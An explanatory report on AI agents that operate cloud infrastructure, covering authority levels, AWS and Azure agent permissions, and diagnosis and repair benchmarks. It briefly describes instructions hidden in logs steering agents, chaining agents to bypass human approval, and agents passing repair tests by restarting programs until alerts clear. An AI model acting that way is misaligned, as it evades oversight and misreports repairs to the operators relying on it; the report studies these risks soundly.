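# AI agents that run computing infrastructure, and the risk of depending on them

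## What does it mean for an AI agent to run computing infrastructure?

Computing infrastructure is the servers, networks, storage, databases and cloud services on which other software runs, such as a bank's app or a hospital's booking page. For decades, engineers have set up, changed, monitored and repaired it with the help of scripts and other automation that they wrote themselves. Companies are now beginning to hand parts of this work to AI agents, which are language models that can take actions on a system as well as produce text about it.

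A small online shoe shop, for example, might rent its computing infrastructure from a cloud provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS). A few virtual machines, each a rented share of a physical computer, display the catalogue. A checkout program takes orders and a payment program charges cards. A database records the stock and the orders, a storage service holds the photographs, and a network connects all of these parts.

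### Who operates it, and what the work is

Companies traditionally employed system administrators for this, in a team separate from the programmers. The *Introduction* to Google's handbook on running large services explains that such a team has to grow with the traffic, because its members make changes and handle faults by hand. In 2003 Google put a software engineer in charge of a seven-person production team, and site reliability engineering (SRE) grew out of it. SRE teams operate a service and also write software to replace their own manual work. Google caps tickets, on-call duty and manual tasks at half of their time. People wanted systems that repair themselves long before language models existed.

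Much of the work involves changing the system. Provisioning means obtaining new capacity and putting it into service. Before a sale, for example, the shop adds two virtual machines, adjusts the load balancer that spreads visitors across them, and checks that the new machines return correct responses. Configuring means making smaller, constant edits, such as installing a new version of the payment program or setting a longer timeout. Google attributes roughly 70% of outages to changes in a live system. An agent usually repairs a system by changing it, so most repairs also risk causing an outage.

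The rest of the work is watching for problems and responding to them. Monitoring software raises an alert when a person must act at once, and files a ticket when action within a few days will do. An alert "pages" the engineer on call, through a phone they carry. Engineers take turns being on call, often day and night. Google's *Being On-Call* gives typical response times of 5 minutes for services that people use directly and 30 minutes for less urgent ones.

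A service that promises to be available 99.99% of the time can be down for only about 13 minutes in a 90-day quarter (0.01% of 129,600 minutes). An engineer who needs five minutes to reach a keyboard has used more than a third of that before reading any logs. On-call rotas are also expensive. If two people are always on call, in week-long shifts, and nobody is on call more than one week in four, a single site needs at least eight engineers, which may be more engineers than a shoe shop employs.

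### An incident from detection to repair

An incident is a period when a service falls below its agreed standard or is at serious risk of doing so. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI in this kind of work, divides incident handling into six stages: detect, triage, localise, diagnose, mitigate and learn. Its worked example applies easily to the shoe shop.

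The shop releases a new version of its payment program that keeps data in memory and never throws any away. As memory fills up, the program keeps pausing to try to free space, and payments slow down. When the checkout program gets no answer in time, it tries again, and the extra traffic slows payments further. Eventually customers give up on their orders.

Detection is the alert about slow checkouts. Triage groups it with related alerts and finds the person responsible. Localising the fault means tracing it to the payment program, although the symptom appears at the checkout. Diagnosis explains how the fault slows checkouts. The engineer then mitigates the problem with a rollback, which removes the fault by returning the system to the earlier working version. Restarting the payment program would only empty its memory, so checkouts would speed up but the trouble would return an hour later.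 Even after the rollback, the incident continues until the backlog has cleared. Learning might mean adding a test that catches runaway memory use before the next release.

Zhao and colleagues define the root cause as the earliest condition in the chain that an operator could have acted on. In the shop example, that is the faulty release. This definition identifies what to fix, which need not be the first event or the component with the worst-looking metrics.

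### What operators can see and what they can change

Engineers follow such a chain through telemetry, the data that a running system emits about itself. OpenTelemetry's *Observability primer* explains the main forms. A log is a timestamped message, a metric is a number aggregated over time, such as the error rate, and a trace records the path of one request through the programs that handle it. In the shop, a metric shows that checkouts have slowed, a trace shows that the delay is in the payment step, and a log records the pauses. If nobody set up the trace, neither an engineer nor a model can recover it afterwards.

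Changes go through the control plane, the part of a system that decides and alters how the rest is configured. AWS's *Control planes and data planes* contrasts it with the data plane, which does the serving, such as delivering a photograph or answering a database query. Launching a virtual machine is a control-plane action that requires AWS to find a physical host with room, attach a network interface, prepare a disk, generate credentials and add firewall rules. Control planes are more complicated than data planes and statistically more likely to fail. A shop whose machines are already running can often keep selling shoes while the control plane is down, but it cannot launch a replacement for a machine that breaks.

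Many companies operate the control plane through infrastructure as code instead of by hand. They describe the infrastructure they want in files, and a program makes the real infrastructure match. With Terraform, a widely used tool for this, the shop's file would specify four web servers and one database. According to HashiCorp's *What is Infrastructure as Code with Terraform?*, engineers write the file and can store it with its full history, then Terraform previews the changes before making them. A separate state file tracks what exists. A person can review the preview and object, and HashiCorp's *What is Terraform?* puts approval just before the final step.

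The file can also go out of date. If somebody resizes a machine directly through the provider's website during an incident, for example, the file no longer matches the real system. Engineers call this configuration drift. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Systems Foundation for Agentic Cloud Management* that websites, command lines and Terraform all make changes by calling the provider's programming interface. An agent can therefore either propose an edit to a file that people review or call the provider directly.

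How an agent can act depends on its permissions. Write access is permission to change a running system, not just read its state. AWS's *Access levels in policy summaries* sorts permissions into listing, reading, tagging, writing and managing permissions themselves. The writing category is broad. For the service that might hold the shop's photographs, it includes both uploading one picture and deleting a whole storage container. A manager who grants an agent full write access so that it can tidy up image files has also allowed it to delete whole containers.

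### From language model to operations agent

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text, so it cannot restart a server. It needs tools to do that. The software developer Willison (2025) defines an agent by its use of tools in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal."

Ordinary software around the model, often called a harness, supplies a list of tools with a description of each, such as "search the logs" or "restart a program". The model produces a request to use one of them. The harness carries out the request and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. This loop repeats until the task is finished or the harness reaches a limit, such as a maximum number of rounds.

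Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes agents from workflows. In a workflow, programmers fix the sequence of steps in advance and the model carries out some of them, whereas in an agent the model decides the sequence itself. Agents suit incident response because nobody knows beforehand which log will matter, but they bring what Anthropic calls "the potential for compounding errors", because an early misreading can affect every later step.

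An operations agent is a language model with tools that an organisation uses to configure, diagnose or repair computing infrastructure over several steps. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) describes what such an agent should do when a service slows down after a routine release. The agent looks up recent changes and who owns them, runs a few queries to distinguish between possible causes, and proposes a remedy, such as switching off the new feature. Any change must then pass automatic policy checks and is applied first to a small part of the system, with a rollback ready.

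Zhao and colleagues put the agent's choice into a formula. With simpler letters than theirs, it comes to this:

$$s \sim \pi(C, E, M, K, T, P), \qquad \text{if } s \text{ is an action, then } s \in A$$

Here $s$ is the next step and $\pi$ is the agent's way of choosing it. The left half lists the inputs to this choice: the current candidate causes ($C$), the telemetry observed so far ($E$), the map of which component depends on which ($M$), stored knowledge such as repair manuals ($K$), the available tools ($T$) and the permissions ($P$). The step may be another query, a test, a call for human help, a decision to stop, or an action. The right half requires any action to belong to $A$, the set of actions the agent may carry out without asking anyone. More evidence can reduce the model's uncertainty, but it cannot enlarge that set. In practice, this holds only where software outside the model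 enforces the limit, and telling the model in its instructions not to delete databases does not enforce it.

### Four levels of authority

"Running" infrastructure can mean anything from giving advice to acting alone at night. Zhao and colleagues grade systems by the strongest thing they do without a new human decision. Below their scale of agents sits a level for plain analytic programs that score or rank data (L0). The other four look like this in the shoe shop's incident:

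| Authority level | What the agent may do | In the shoe shop | What people still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1: advise | Summarise, explain and recommend | Reads the alerts that an engineer supplies and suggests a rollback | Choose the evidence and carry out every step |
| L2: investigate read-only | Choose and run its own queries | Searches logs and traces and names the new payment release as the cause | Judge the conclusion and make every change |
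| L3: make supervised changes | Prepare a limited change, and execute it after approval | Shows a preview of the rollback and runs it when the on-call engineer agrees | Approve each change |
| L4: act alone within set limits | Detect, investigate and carry out reversible actions that people approved in advance | Rolls back one machine at 2 a.m., checks that payments recover, then rolls back the rest | Set the limits, review exceptions and keep a kill switch |

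These levels describe an agent's permissions and indicate little about its skill. An excellent model with read-only tools stays at L2, and a mediocre model is at L4 if it has a restart tool and standing approval to use it.

The levels are less distinct in practice than in the table. An engineer who approves every preview without reading it has turned L3 into something close to L4, and nobody has recorded the change. Bilal and colleagues distinguish between proposing a change and executing it, which the table blurs. An agent that only drafts edits to the shop's Terraform file needs no write access to the running system. An agent with an administrator's full credentials and no limits falls outside the scale, since even L4 assumes reversible actions and a kill switch, but nothing technical prevents a company from setting up such an agent.

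### The argument in premises

The case for giving agents more authority starts from those 13 minutes. "Humans add latency," according to Google's handbook, and an agent that starts work within seconds could end many incidents before an engineer begins. People who worry about agents can accept this and still be concerned about outages that the agent cannot end or that it caused. A company could have less downtime every year and still be less able to handle a critical outage, so average repair times will not settle the dispute.

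Their argument has three premises:

1. The operation of computing infrastructure is passing from people and fixed programs to language models.
2. Language models fail, and attackers can exploit them, in ways that earlier automation did not allow.
3. Once an organisation relies on them for this work, it cannot easily go back.

The conclusion that operations agents form a new layer of dependence beneath other software depends on all three premises. If reliance were easy to reverse, a company could switch off a troublesome agent and carry on. If models failed only in the ways scripts do, the dependence would be familiar, like the shop's dependence on its cloud provider.

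Official guidance supports the claim that models are taking over the operation of infrastructure. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, and five partner agencies introduced their joint guidance by observing that agents are "increasingly integrated into mission-critical environments". Li and colleagues note that the three big American cloud providers all offer agents for operating and troubleshooting systems. But the availability of these agents doesn't show how much authority organisations give them. To test the claim, we need to know how many organisations let agents change important systems, at L3 or L4, and how many of those changes no person looked at. If most deployed agents only read and advise, the claim is a forecast rather than a description of current practice. The shift could also happen without anyone choosing it. *From Reactive to Autonomous* (2026), a paper on cloud networks,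 warns of "authority creep", in which a system gradually begins to act outside the range for which anyone has validated it.

*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) describes kinds of failure that may be new. A model may confuse the live system with a test copy because their names are similar, or act on outdated measurements. Text in a log, possibly written by an outsider, may steer the model away from its instructions. *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*, from the US standards agency NIST, likewise refers to "unique security challenges".

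But not every incident involving an agent supports the premise. Li and colleagues describe one agent trying to delete a virtual machine permanently while another tries to delete and recreate it. The second agent rebuilds the machine, and the first, still retrying, deletes the replacement. Two carelessly written scripts could do the same. Stronger evidence comes from cases where the model misread the situation and a script with the same permissions would have done no harm, and from attacks that work through text the agent reads. If most incidents came from excessive permissions and missing backups, the premise would be weaker, because a tired engineer could have done the same damage.

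The difficulty of going back is the hardest of the three to observe. Google's on-call chapter warns of "operational underload", in which engineers who seldom deal with live systems lose touch with them and discover the gaps in their knowledge only when an incident occurs. It recommends putting every engineer on call at least once or twice a quarter and holding regular drills. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026), which sorts 8,356 risk scenarios for AI agents at work, finds a slow and largely invisible loss of skill even where agents only assist. If that is right, L1 and L2 are not automatically safe from this problem. However, scenarios describe what could happen and do not measure skill. Better evidence would come from teams that had to manage without their agent, in a drill or a real outage, and from companies that tried to withdraw one. The premise would be weaker if engineers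 could take over and lose only some time. It would be stronger if they could no longer find the fault, or if the outage that broke the shop also took down the agent meant to repair it.

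## How much of this work has been handed to AI agents?

On Neon, a database platform owned by the software company Databricks, AI agents created 0.1% of new databases in October 2023 and 80% in October 2025. Agents appear to have taken over most of this work.

But the figure covers a single platform, and it counts every database that agents create, whether or not a business depends on it. Coding agents, which write software, often create a database to test an app and discard it soon afterwards. If an engineer at the shoe shop creates one database this month to hold the next ten years of orders, and a coding agent creates four to test new web pages and deletes them by evening, agents have created 80% of the month's databases, but the shop depends only on the engineer's. Neon's figure is good evidence that agents provision a lot of temporary infrastructure, but it isn't much evidence of who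 looks after production systems, the live ones that customers use.

The permissions of commercial operations agents are more informative, because they determine what an agent could do to a production system.

### What AWS's agent may change

AWS made its DevOps Agent generally available on 31 March 2026 and renamed it AWS Ops Agent in early December (AWS, 2026). Microsoft's counterpart is Azure SRE Agent, and Google's is Gemini Cloud Assist. AWS and Microsoft publish detailed rules about what their agents may change.

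AWS's agent starts investigating when an alert arrives. It reads telemetry, code and deployment records, looks for the cause and sends its findings to the team, for instance through a chat channel. For almost five months after its release it could do little else, which put it at L2. In June AWS told customers that the agent's tools could not modify their resources, except to open tickets and support cases. AWS presented this limit as a defence against malicious instructions hidden in logs and other data, since an agent without write access cannot carry out an instruction to alter the infrastructure.

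On 25 August AWS added "directed actions", operations that a person explicitly asks the agent to perform. Read-only actions are available from the start. According to AWS's *What's new*, actions that create or modify resources are off by default.

Takayama (2026) tested the feature that week in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations (agent actions)*. An administrator first gives the agent a role (AWS's term for a set of permissions that a program can take on) and then turns on agent actions in the settings. AWS's ready-made policy for this role, *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy*, allows almost every operation on every resource and mainly excludes the services that manage accounts, identities and credentials.

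The role only sets the upper limit on what the agent can do, however. An operator has to approve each change the agent proposes, and AWS then issues temporary credentials for just that operation. The agent is also limited to a list of supported operations that AWS maintains. Some operations stay blocked even if the role allows them and the operator approves. For example, the agent cannot delete a database or a virtual machine, or loosen the boundaries on its own permissions.

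Takayama broke two demonstration systems on purpose. In one, Takayama deleted the firewall rule that lets traffic reach a database. The agent investigated and produced a repair plan, but AWS's list did not include the operation for restoring such a rule, so the repair stopped. In the other, the fault was in the network route that connects private machines to the internet. The agent proposed a new route and added it after Takayama pressed "Approve", and the application recovered.

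This is L3, and protection has weakened in one respect. In June, AWS's own tools could not make a harmful change. Customers who have enabled directed actions now rely partly on the person who triggers an action to prevent harm.

AWS has continued to expand what the agent can do. Its *Document history* records that in November AWS expanded directed actions in outside services such as GitHub, which stores code, and PagerDuty, which pages engineers. AWS also let customers connect all of an organisation's accounts at once. On 2 December it documented repair plans that the agent runs one stage at a time and that an operator can stop or roll back. AWS still promises that the agent will run actions only after customers approve them.

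### Azure's autonomous mode

Microsoft leaves more of the decision to the customer. Azure SRE Agent investigates by itself, then either proposes a change and waits for approval, in Review mode, or makes the change without waiting, in Autonomous mode. According to *Run Modes*, a demonstration site that summarises Microsoft's documentation, Review is the default and is recommended for production incidents. Microsoft's *User Roles and Permissions* adds that only administrators can approve a proposal.

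A separate setting governs the agent's access. Microsoft's *Agent permissions in Azure SRE Agent* describes a Reader level, at which the agent can only look at resources and must request temporary access before it acts, and a Privileged level, at which it has standing permission to change them. Microsoft tells customers that the agent can run any command they could run through Azure's command line.

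| | AWS Ops Agent | Azure SRE Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Reads and recommends; changes are off | Proposes changes and waits |
| Who approves a change | An operator, every time | An administrator in Review mode, nobody in Autonomous mode |
| What it can change once enabled | Operations on AWS's list that the customer's role also allows; no deletions | Anything on Azure's command line that its permissions allow |
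| Highest authority level on offer | L3 | L4 |

An Azure customer could even go past L4, by giving an agent in Autonomous mode permission to run irreversible commands.

Microsoft's *Run modes* recommends introducing autonomy gradually. A team observes the agent's proposals for two to four weeks, identifies the patterns the team consistently approves, and switches those triggers to Autonomous. This is a sensible way to begin, but a month may include only a few incidents of each kind, and even 20 good proposals in a row would be modest evidence. An agent whose proposals were wrong 14% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of such a run, if each case were independent (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). People may also approve bad proposals because they are tired or in a hurry.

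### Ways around the approval step

These settings govern one agent, but a customer can connect that agent to other software that acts on its findings. AWS explains how to set up a small program that passes the operations agent's finished repair plan to a coding agent, which edits the application and infrastructure files and pushes the changes to the company's repository.

The operations agent has changed nothing, and its settings still show read-only access. If an engineer must review every edit to the repository, the arrangement amounts to L3. If other software applies those edits automatically, the two agents together can alter the live system without any human decision. AWS has also published a method for "controlled self-healing" of clusters (groups of machines that run programs together), in which its agent works with remote agents.

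An inventory of agents and their permissions can understate how much authority a company has handed over. An auditor would need to follow a proposed change to production and note each point where a person could have stopped it.

### How much authority companies actually grant

Product settings show what customers can do, but there is little public evidence of what they choose. Wheatley (2026), in *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control*, reports that most businesses still have a person review an agent's critical decisions, and that many users find this frustrating because the agents are constantly waiting for people. This is a journalist's impression of agents in general, not a count of operations teams.

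Six customers appear in AWS's launch post and on its current product page, and all six describe using its agent for investigations. Granola, which makes a note-taking app, has the agent start work automatically on severe alarms. United Airlines receives a diagnosis and steps for fixing the problem. T-Mobile was still running a pilot. None describes an agent changing a live system. AWS also reports that Nubank, a bank with more than 140 million customers, automated its disaster recovery with the agent, which suggests the agent has a larger role there.

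Some of the data for a proper survey already exists. AWS logs each approval and action under the name of the operator who approved it, so a company could check how long its engineers spend on each approval. A typical time of three seconds would suggest that they approve requests without reading them.

AWS clearly expects customers to want to give agents more autonomy. On 1 December it released a preview of AWS Greenlight, a service that turns a customer's rules for its agents into formal logic. According to Wheatley, AWS then proves mathematically that an agent will stay within those rules. If this works as described, companies could drop some approvals without giving an agent unlimited freedom. But a proof covers only the rules that somebody thought to write, so an agent barred from deleting databases could still roll back the wrong program.

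### The published research

Zhao and colleagues audited 22 systems built on language models, which they found in a literature search that ended in August 2026. They classified each system by the strongest behaviour its developers had tested, rather than what its design might permit. Fourteen give advice (L1), six investigate with read-only access (L2), none makes supervised changes (L3), and two act alone within limits (L4). Twelve are for diagnosis, and only four concern repairs.

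The audit also grades the evidence behind each system. A higher grade means a more demanding test, and does not mean a more capable system. For an agent that rolls back faulty releases at the shoe shop, the grades would look like this:

| Evidence grade | Kind of test | At the shoe shop |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | None; the system is a proposal | Engineers draw a diagram of the agent |
| E1 | Benchmark or artificial faults | They break a copy of the shop and score the agent's response |
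| E2 | Replay of real incidents | They give it last year's telemetry and compare its answers with the known causes |
| E3 | Real use or a user study | On-call engineers work with it |
| E4 | Controlled comparison in production | They use it for some live incidents and not for others, then compare recovery times and side effects |

The step from E3 to E4 matters most here. Zhao and colleagues point out that deployment shows that people use a system, not that outcomes improved. Engineers might like an agent that writes clear summaries and still take just as long to end an outage. The grade also applies only to the part of the system that the developers tested. If a company uses a program in production to collect logs but has tested the language model's diagnoses only on old incidents, the diagnoses stay at E2.

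Twelve of the 22 systems have some E3 evidence, and 11 of those 12 only advise or investigate. The exception is Nissist, one of two systems among the 22 that can make changes. It works from a company's troubleshooting guides, carries out the steps its tools support and leaves the rest to the engineer. Its developers tested it in a small study with 20 on-call engineers and five incidents, and did not analyze rollback.

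The other is STRATUS, which has E1 evidence from interactive benchmarks. It separates agents that only read from an agent that makes repairs, and it can undo a repair that fails. Its developers guarantee that a repair will not leave the system worse off, but only under several assumptions, including that nothing else changes the system at the same time and that undoing an action restores the earlier state. These conditions are hard to meet during an outage, when engineers and automatic scaling programs may be making changes at once.

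Neither system has E4 evidence. The only E4 result in the literature that Zhao and colleagues reviewed is for Narya, an older system without a language model. Narya predicts failures that would affect virtual machines and takes preventive steps from a short list, and its developers compared outcomes in production over 15 months. This comparison was feasible because Narya could take only a few well-understood actions, so its developers could define success and harm in advance. An agent that can run any command is much harder to test this way, and a mistake during the test would affect real customers.

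The audit is a poor guide to what companies use today. Going by publication dates, 13 of the 22 systems appeared in 2023 or 2024, and only one in 2026. Zhao and colleagues also left out systems known only from marketing claims. The effect is clearest at L3, where they found no systems, although AWS and Microsoft both now sell agents that make changes after a person approves them. Supervised change is therefore a standard commercial product with almost no published research behind it. The audit is still strong evidence of how little anyone has shown publicly about agents with write access.

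### AWS's claims about faster repairs

AWS reported at launch that customers and partners in the preview had seen "up to 75%" lower mean time to resolution (the average time from the start of an incident to its end) and 94% accuracy in finding root causes. These are reports from users of a deployed product, so they count as E3 at best. They are good evidence that some organisations find the agent useful, but they cannot establish how much faster it makes repairs in general, and the 75% figure is only the best result.

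The individual cases show why a comparison group matters. Western Governors University, an online university in the United States, resolved one disruption in 28 minutes instead of "an estimated two hours", which AWS presents as a 77% improvement. Nobody handled the same incident without the agent, so the size of the saving depends on that estimate. If the engineers would have needed only one hour, the improvement falls to 53%.

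Zenchef, which makes software for restaurants, completed an investigation in 20 to 30 minutes that it thought would have taken one to two hours by hand. AWS calls this a reduction of roughly 75%, but those ranges allow anything from 50% to 83%. The times cover only the investigation, and an engineer still had to fix the fault afterwards.

The accuracy figure is harder to interpret because it depends on which incidents count. Suppose an agent is given 100 incidents, names a cause for 50 and is right about 47. Its accuracy is 94% on the incidents it attempted and 47% overall. Zhao and colleagues therefore recommend reporting both numbers, and they note that accuracy on realistic benchmarks remains low. Someone also has to establish the true cause of each incident, which is not always easy. In its launch post, AWS attributed the Zenchef problem to a permissions error on a server. Its current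 product page instead attributes the problem to a new version of a program that could not handle an unfamiliar value in a database. The hackathon, the quotation and the time saved are the same in both accounts.

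## How do AI agents configure and repair systems, and how often do they succeed?

Researchers can avoid disputes over the true cause of an incident by planting the fault themselves. Most public tests of operations agents work this way, which makes them E1 evidence. Some tests end when the agent names a cause, while others continue until the system has recovered. The shoe shop's faulty payment release includes every step these tests measure.

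### One repair, step by step

The new release contains a cache, which keeps recently used data in memory so that the program doesn't have to fetch it again. Caches normally discard old entries, but this one has no size limit. Suppose the payment program has 4 GB of memory and normally uses 1 GB, and the cache grows by 50 MB a minute. An hour after the release, the memory is full. The program then pauses to free unused memory (garbage collection), but it can free almost none because the cache still holds every entry. The repeated pauses slow down payments, and the checkout program retries the ones that take too long.

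The incident begins with an alert about slow checkouts. An agent that looked only for the program with the worst metrics would probably blame the checkout program. Zhao and colleagues warn that retries and queues can make a program affected by a fault look more abnormal than the program that caused the fault.

The agent therefore needs several candidate explanations, and it has to choose queries whose results would differ between them:

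| Possible cause | What the agent would see if this were true | What it finds |
|---|---|---|
| More customers than usual | More new orders before the slowdown | Payment requests have risen, but new orders have not |
| A slow card company | Long waits in the step that contacts the card company | That step takes its normal time |
| A slow database | Database queries that take longer than usual | Queries take their normal time |
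| The new payment release | Trouble inside the payment program that builds up after the release | Memory use has climbed since the release, and the log records longer and longer pauses |

If the agent counted only payment requests, it would see a surge and might add more machines. Because it also counts orders, it can tell that the extra requests are retries.

When the agent makes a diagnosis, Zhao and colleagues recommend that it keep observed facts separate from inferences, recording the source and time of each fact and the uncertainty of each inference. For example, "Memory use rose from 1 GB to 4 GB in an hour" is an observed fact, and "the new release caused the slowdown" is an inference. An engineer who has to approve the repair can then check the facts and question the inferences drawn from them.

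Restarting the payment program would clear the alert, but only until the cache filled up again. An agent that restarted the program every hour could keep the shop open for weeks, recording each incident as resolved. Each restart would also erase the contents of the memory, the best evidence of what had filled it.

After a rollback, memory use levels off because the previous version's cache discards old entries. Engineers sometimes restart a program first to gain time, which is reasonable as long as somebody still looks for the cause.

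Ten minutes later, both repairs look successful because checkouts are fast and no alert is active. However, memory use has risen to 1.5 GB after the restart, while it has stayed near 1 GB after the rollback. To confirm recovery, the agent has to check that trend or keep watching for longer than the fault takes to return.

### Setting up and changing machines

Bilal and colleagues find comparatively strong evidence for agents that read and diagnose, but much less complete evidence for agents that change configurations.

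*Cloud Infrastructure Management in the Age of AI Agents* (Yang, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) compared four agents on routine work with virtual machines in Microsoft's Azure cloud. One agent used the command line, one wrote Python programs using Azure's software library, one wrote Terraform files, and one clicked through Azure's website.

Each agent had three creation tasks, such as setting up three machines on one network. It also had three update tasks, such as attaching a disk to an existing machine, and five monitoring tasks, such as finding out whether a machine was running. The table gives success rates, with the average number of steps in brackets:

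| Interface | Creating | Updating | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command line | 100% (1.6) | 67% (3.0) | 80% (1.0) |
| Python library | 67% (4.5) | 67% (2.0) | 80% (1.25) |
| Terraform | 100% (2.0) | 33% (5.0) | 40% (2.5) |
| Website | 33% (46.0) | 67% (20.0) | 100% (2.75) |

The website agent was slow at creating machines because each click changed the page, and the agent had to look at the page again before the next click. When it had to create several machines, it made repeated mistakes and reached the 100-step limit. The command-line agent could usually do the whole job with one command.

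Updating infrastructure is harder because the agent has to know what already exists. Terraform keeps a record of this, but the record was too long for the model to read in full. Yang and colleagues expected the agent to improve with models that can take in more text.

The hardest update was switching a machine to a cheaper type, which requires destroying it and creating a new one. The Terraform agent did best because it only had to edit one setting, and Terraform handled the rest. The other agents had to save a copy of the machine, destroy the original and rebuild it from the copy. They failed while saving the copy, which is worrying because the next step is to destroy the original.

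The results were reversed for monitoring tasks. Terraform describes what infrastructure should exist but provides little information about a machine's current state, and the agent using it invented commands that Terraform does not have. Azure's website already displays much of that information, and the website agent only had to find it.

These numbers are rough. Every rate is a multiple of one third or one fifth, matching the number of tasks in each group, so the gap between 67% and 33% may be a difference of one task. The models were from the GPT-4 generation, and newer ones would probably do much better.

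The command-line, Python and website agents each completed 67% of the updates, so the website agent did better only than the Terraform agent. These results don't fully support the explanation in Project Vera's *The quest for AI Agents as DevOps* (2026), a later account by the same team. It attributes many failed updates to command-line and Python agents that made changes without first checking the existing configuration, and credits the website agent's better performance to the information on the screen.

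Agents also run into trouble when other people change the same systems. Several engineers and agents may work on the same cloud account, and Li and colleagues point out that nothing coordinates them. Each sends its changes straight to the provider and relies on the provider to reject invalid ones. If the shop's agent tries to resize a machine and receives an unclear error, it may not know whether its request was wrong or a colleague is already changing that machine. An engineer could ask the colleague, but an agent chooses its next step from the error message, so it may "correct" a request that was fine.

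### Finding the cause in recorded data

The OpenRCA benchmark, published in 2025, contains 335 failures from telecom, banking and online-market systems, with 68.5 GB of telemetry. An agent has to name the faulty component, the time of the fault and its cause. The best agent in the original study got all three right in 11.3% of cases.

Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Systematically Fail at Cloud Root Cause Analysis?*, ran the whole benchmark again with five models. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, at 12.5%, and Claude Sonnet 4 did worst, at 3.9%. These models are now old and the scores are mainly of historical interest, but Kim and colleagues also examined how the agents went wrong. They used another AI agent to look for errors in all 1,675 runs and checked its classifications themselves. A single run could contain several kinds of error:

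| Error | Share of runs | What it would look like at the shoe shop |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading the data | 71.2% | The agent sees the rising memory use and calls it normal |
| Skipping relevant components or measurements | 63.9% | It checks processor use but never memory |
| Mistaking a symptom for the cause | 39.9% | It blames the checkout program |
| Relying on one kind of telemetry | 26.9% | It reads the metrics but not the log that records the pauses |

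Better instructions did not solve the problem. When Kim and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4 to write down explicit hypotheses, it searched more widely but misread the data about as often. When they warned it about common errors, it acknowledged the warnings but still made those errors.

One part of OpenRCA's agent plans the investigation and another writes and runs the code. They normally exchange only short summaries. When Kim and colleagues let them also share the code and its full output, communication errors fell by up to 15 percentage points, but correct diagnoses by Gemini 2.5 Pro rose only from one to three out of 41.

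Kim and colleagues conclude that the agent's design is the main bottleneck, because all five models shared it and all five made the same two errors most of the time. This doesn't quite follow, because five models from the same period may also share a weakness. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote almost no faulty code and had almost no communication errors, yet it misread the data in 67% of its runs. Running a much newer model in the same design would help separate the two explanations.

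Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA* (2026) tests newer models on a different benchmark, which has 59 incidents on Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across groups of machines. The agent reads a stored snapshot of each incident and must list the components that caused it. It makes three attempts at each incident.

An agent gets zero for an attempt if it misses any true cause. If it finds them all, its score is the share of its list that is correct. For example, if the payment release is the only cause of the shop's incident, an agent scores 1 for listing only the release, 0.5 for listing both the release and the checkout program, and 0 for listing only the checkout program.

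Claude Opus 4.7 led in May 2026 with 47%. Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark* shows that by late November GPT-5.6 Sol led with 56.2%, followed by Step 5 Preview (55.6%) and Gemini 3.8 Flash (52.5%). GPT-6 Astra used the fewest steps but was not in the top three. An attempt scores nothing unless it finds every cause, and it can score at most 1, so GPT-5.6 Sol must have found all the causes in at least 56.2% of its attempts. That is far better than the OpenRCA results, but the two tests differ too much for the gap to measure progress.

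Longer investigations did not produce better answers. In May, GPT-5.5 averaged 31 steps and scored 46%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged 83 steps and scored 30%. According to Artificial Analysis, models that kept investigating tended to add to their lists side effects or the mechanism that had injected the fault. The second mistake is partly a product of the test, since an engineer who discovered a program deliberately breaking the system would be right to report it.

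A correct answer can also rest on poor evidence. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026), another diagnosis benchmark, describes three investigations in which the agent named the right component and cause without collecting the evidence the benchmark required. The agent might be right again next time, or it might have guessed from a familiar pattern, and an engineer who has to approve a repair would have trouble telling which.

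### Repairing a live system

Repairs cannot be tested on recorded data, so Clark, Su and colleagues (2026) built 90 problems on running systems for *SREGym*. The agent submits a diagnosis and then tries to repair the fault. A language model grades the diagnosis using a nine-question checklist. On a sample of 100 diagnoses, the model agreed with a human expert 95% of the time. Separate programs check whether the fault is gone and the system is healthy.

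Clark and colleagues tested STRATUS, the research agent that can undo failed repairs, and two general coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. They ran every problem three times, both with and without "noise", meaning brief disturbances unrelated to the fault, such as a program that crashes and recovers by itself.

| Agent and model | Correct diagnosis | Successful repair | Both in the same run | Both, with noise |
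|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% | 75.6% | 60.7% | 53.7% |
| STRATUS, Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% | 78.5% | 54.8% | 39.6% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 63.7% | 53.3% | 45.9% |
| STRATUS, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% | 40.4% | 27.4% | 26.7% |

Noise from harmless disturbances made every agent worse at diagnosis. The agents tended to pursue the first plausible anomaly they found, even when it was harmless. In several cases, agents found evidence of the real fault but ignored it because it did not fit the anomaly they were already pursuing.

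In the table, Claude Code repaired 75.6% of the problems in a quiet system but got both the diagnosis and the repair right in only 60.7%. This implies that in about 15% of runs, or one successful repair in five, it fixed the system after submitting a wrong diagnosis.

Clark and colleagues observed that an agent sometimes notices that its repair has not worked, revises its diagnosis and tries again. They also observed agents recognising a familiar symptom and applying a standard remedy without understanding the fault. That may end the incident, but the team can learn the wrong lesson from the agent's report and release the same fault again.

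The standard remedy may also be a restart. In ITBench, the older benchmark on which Artificial Analysis based its test, an agent could pass 8 of the 18 repair problems by restarting programs in a loop until the alert cleared, without fixing anything. SREGym guards against this by checking the state of the system instead of the alerts. A high repair rate from another test is hard to interpret without knowing how the researchers decided that a repair had worked.

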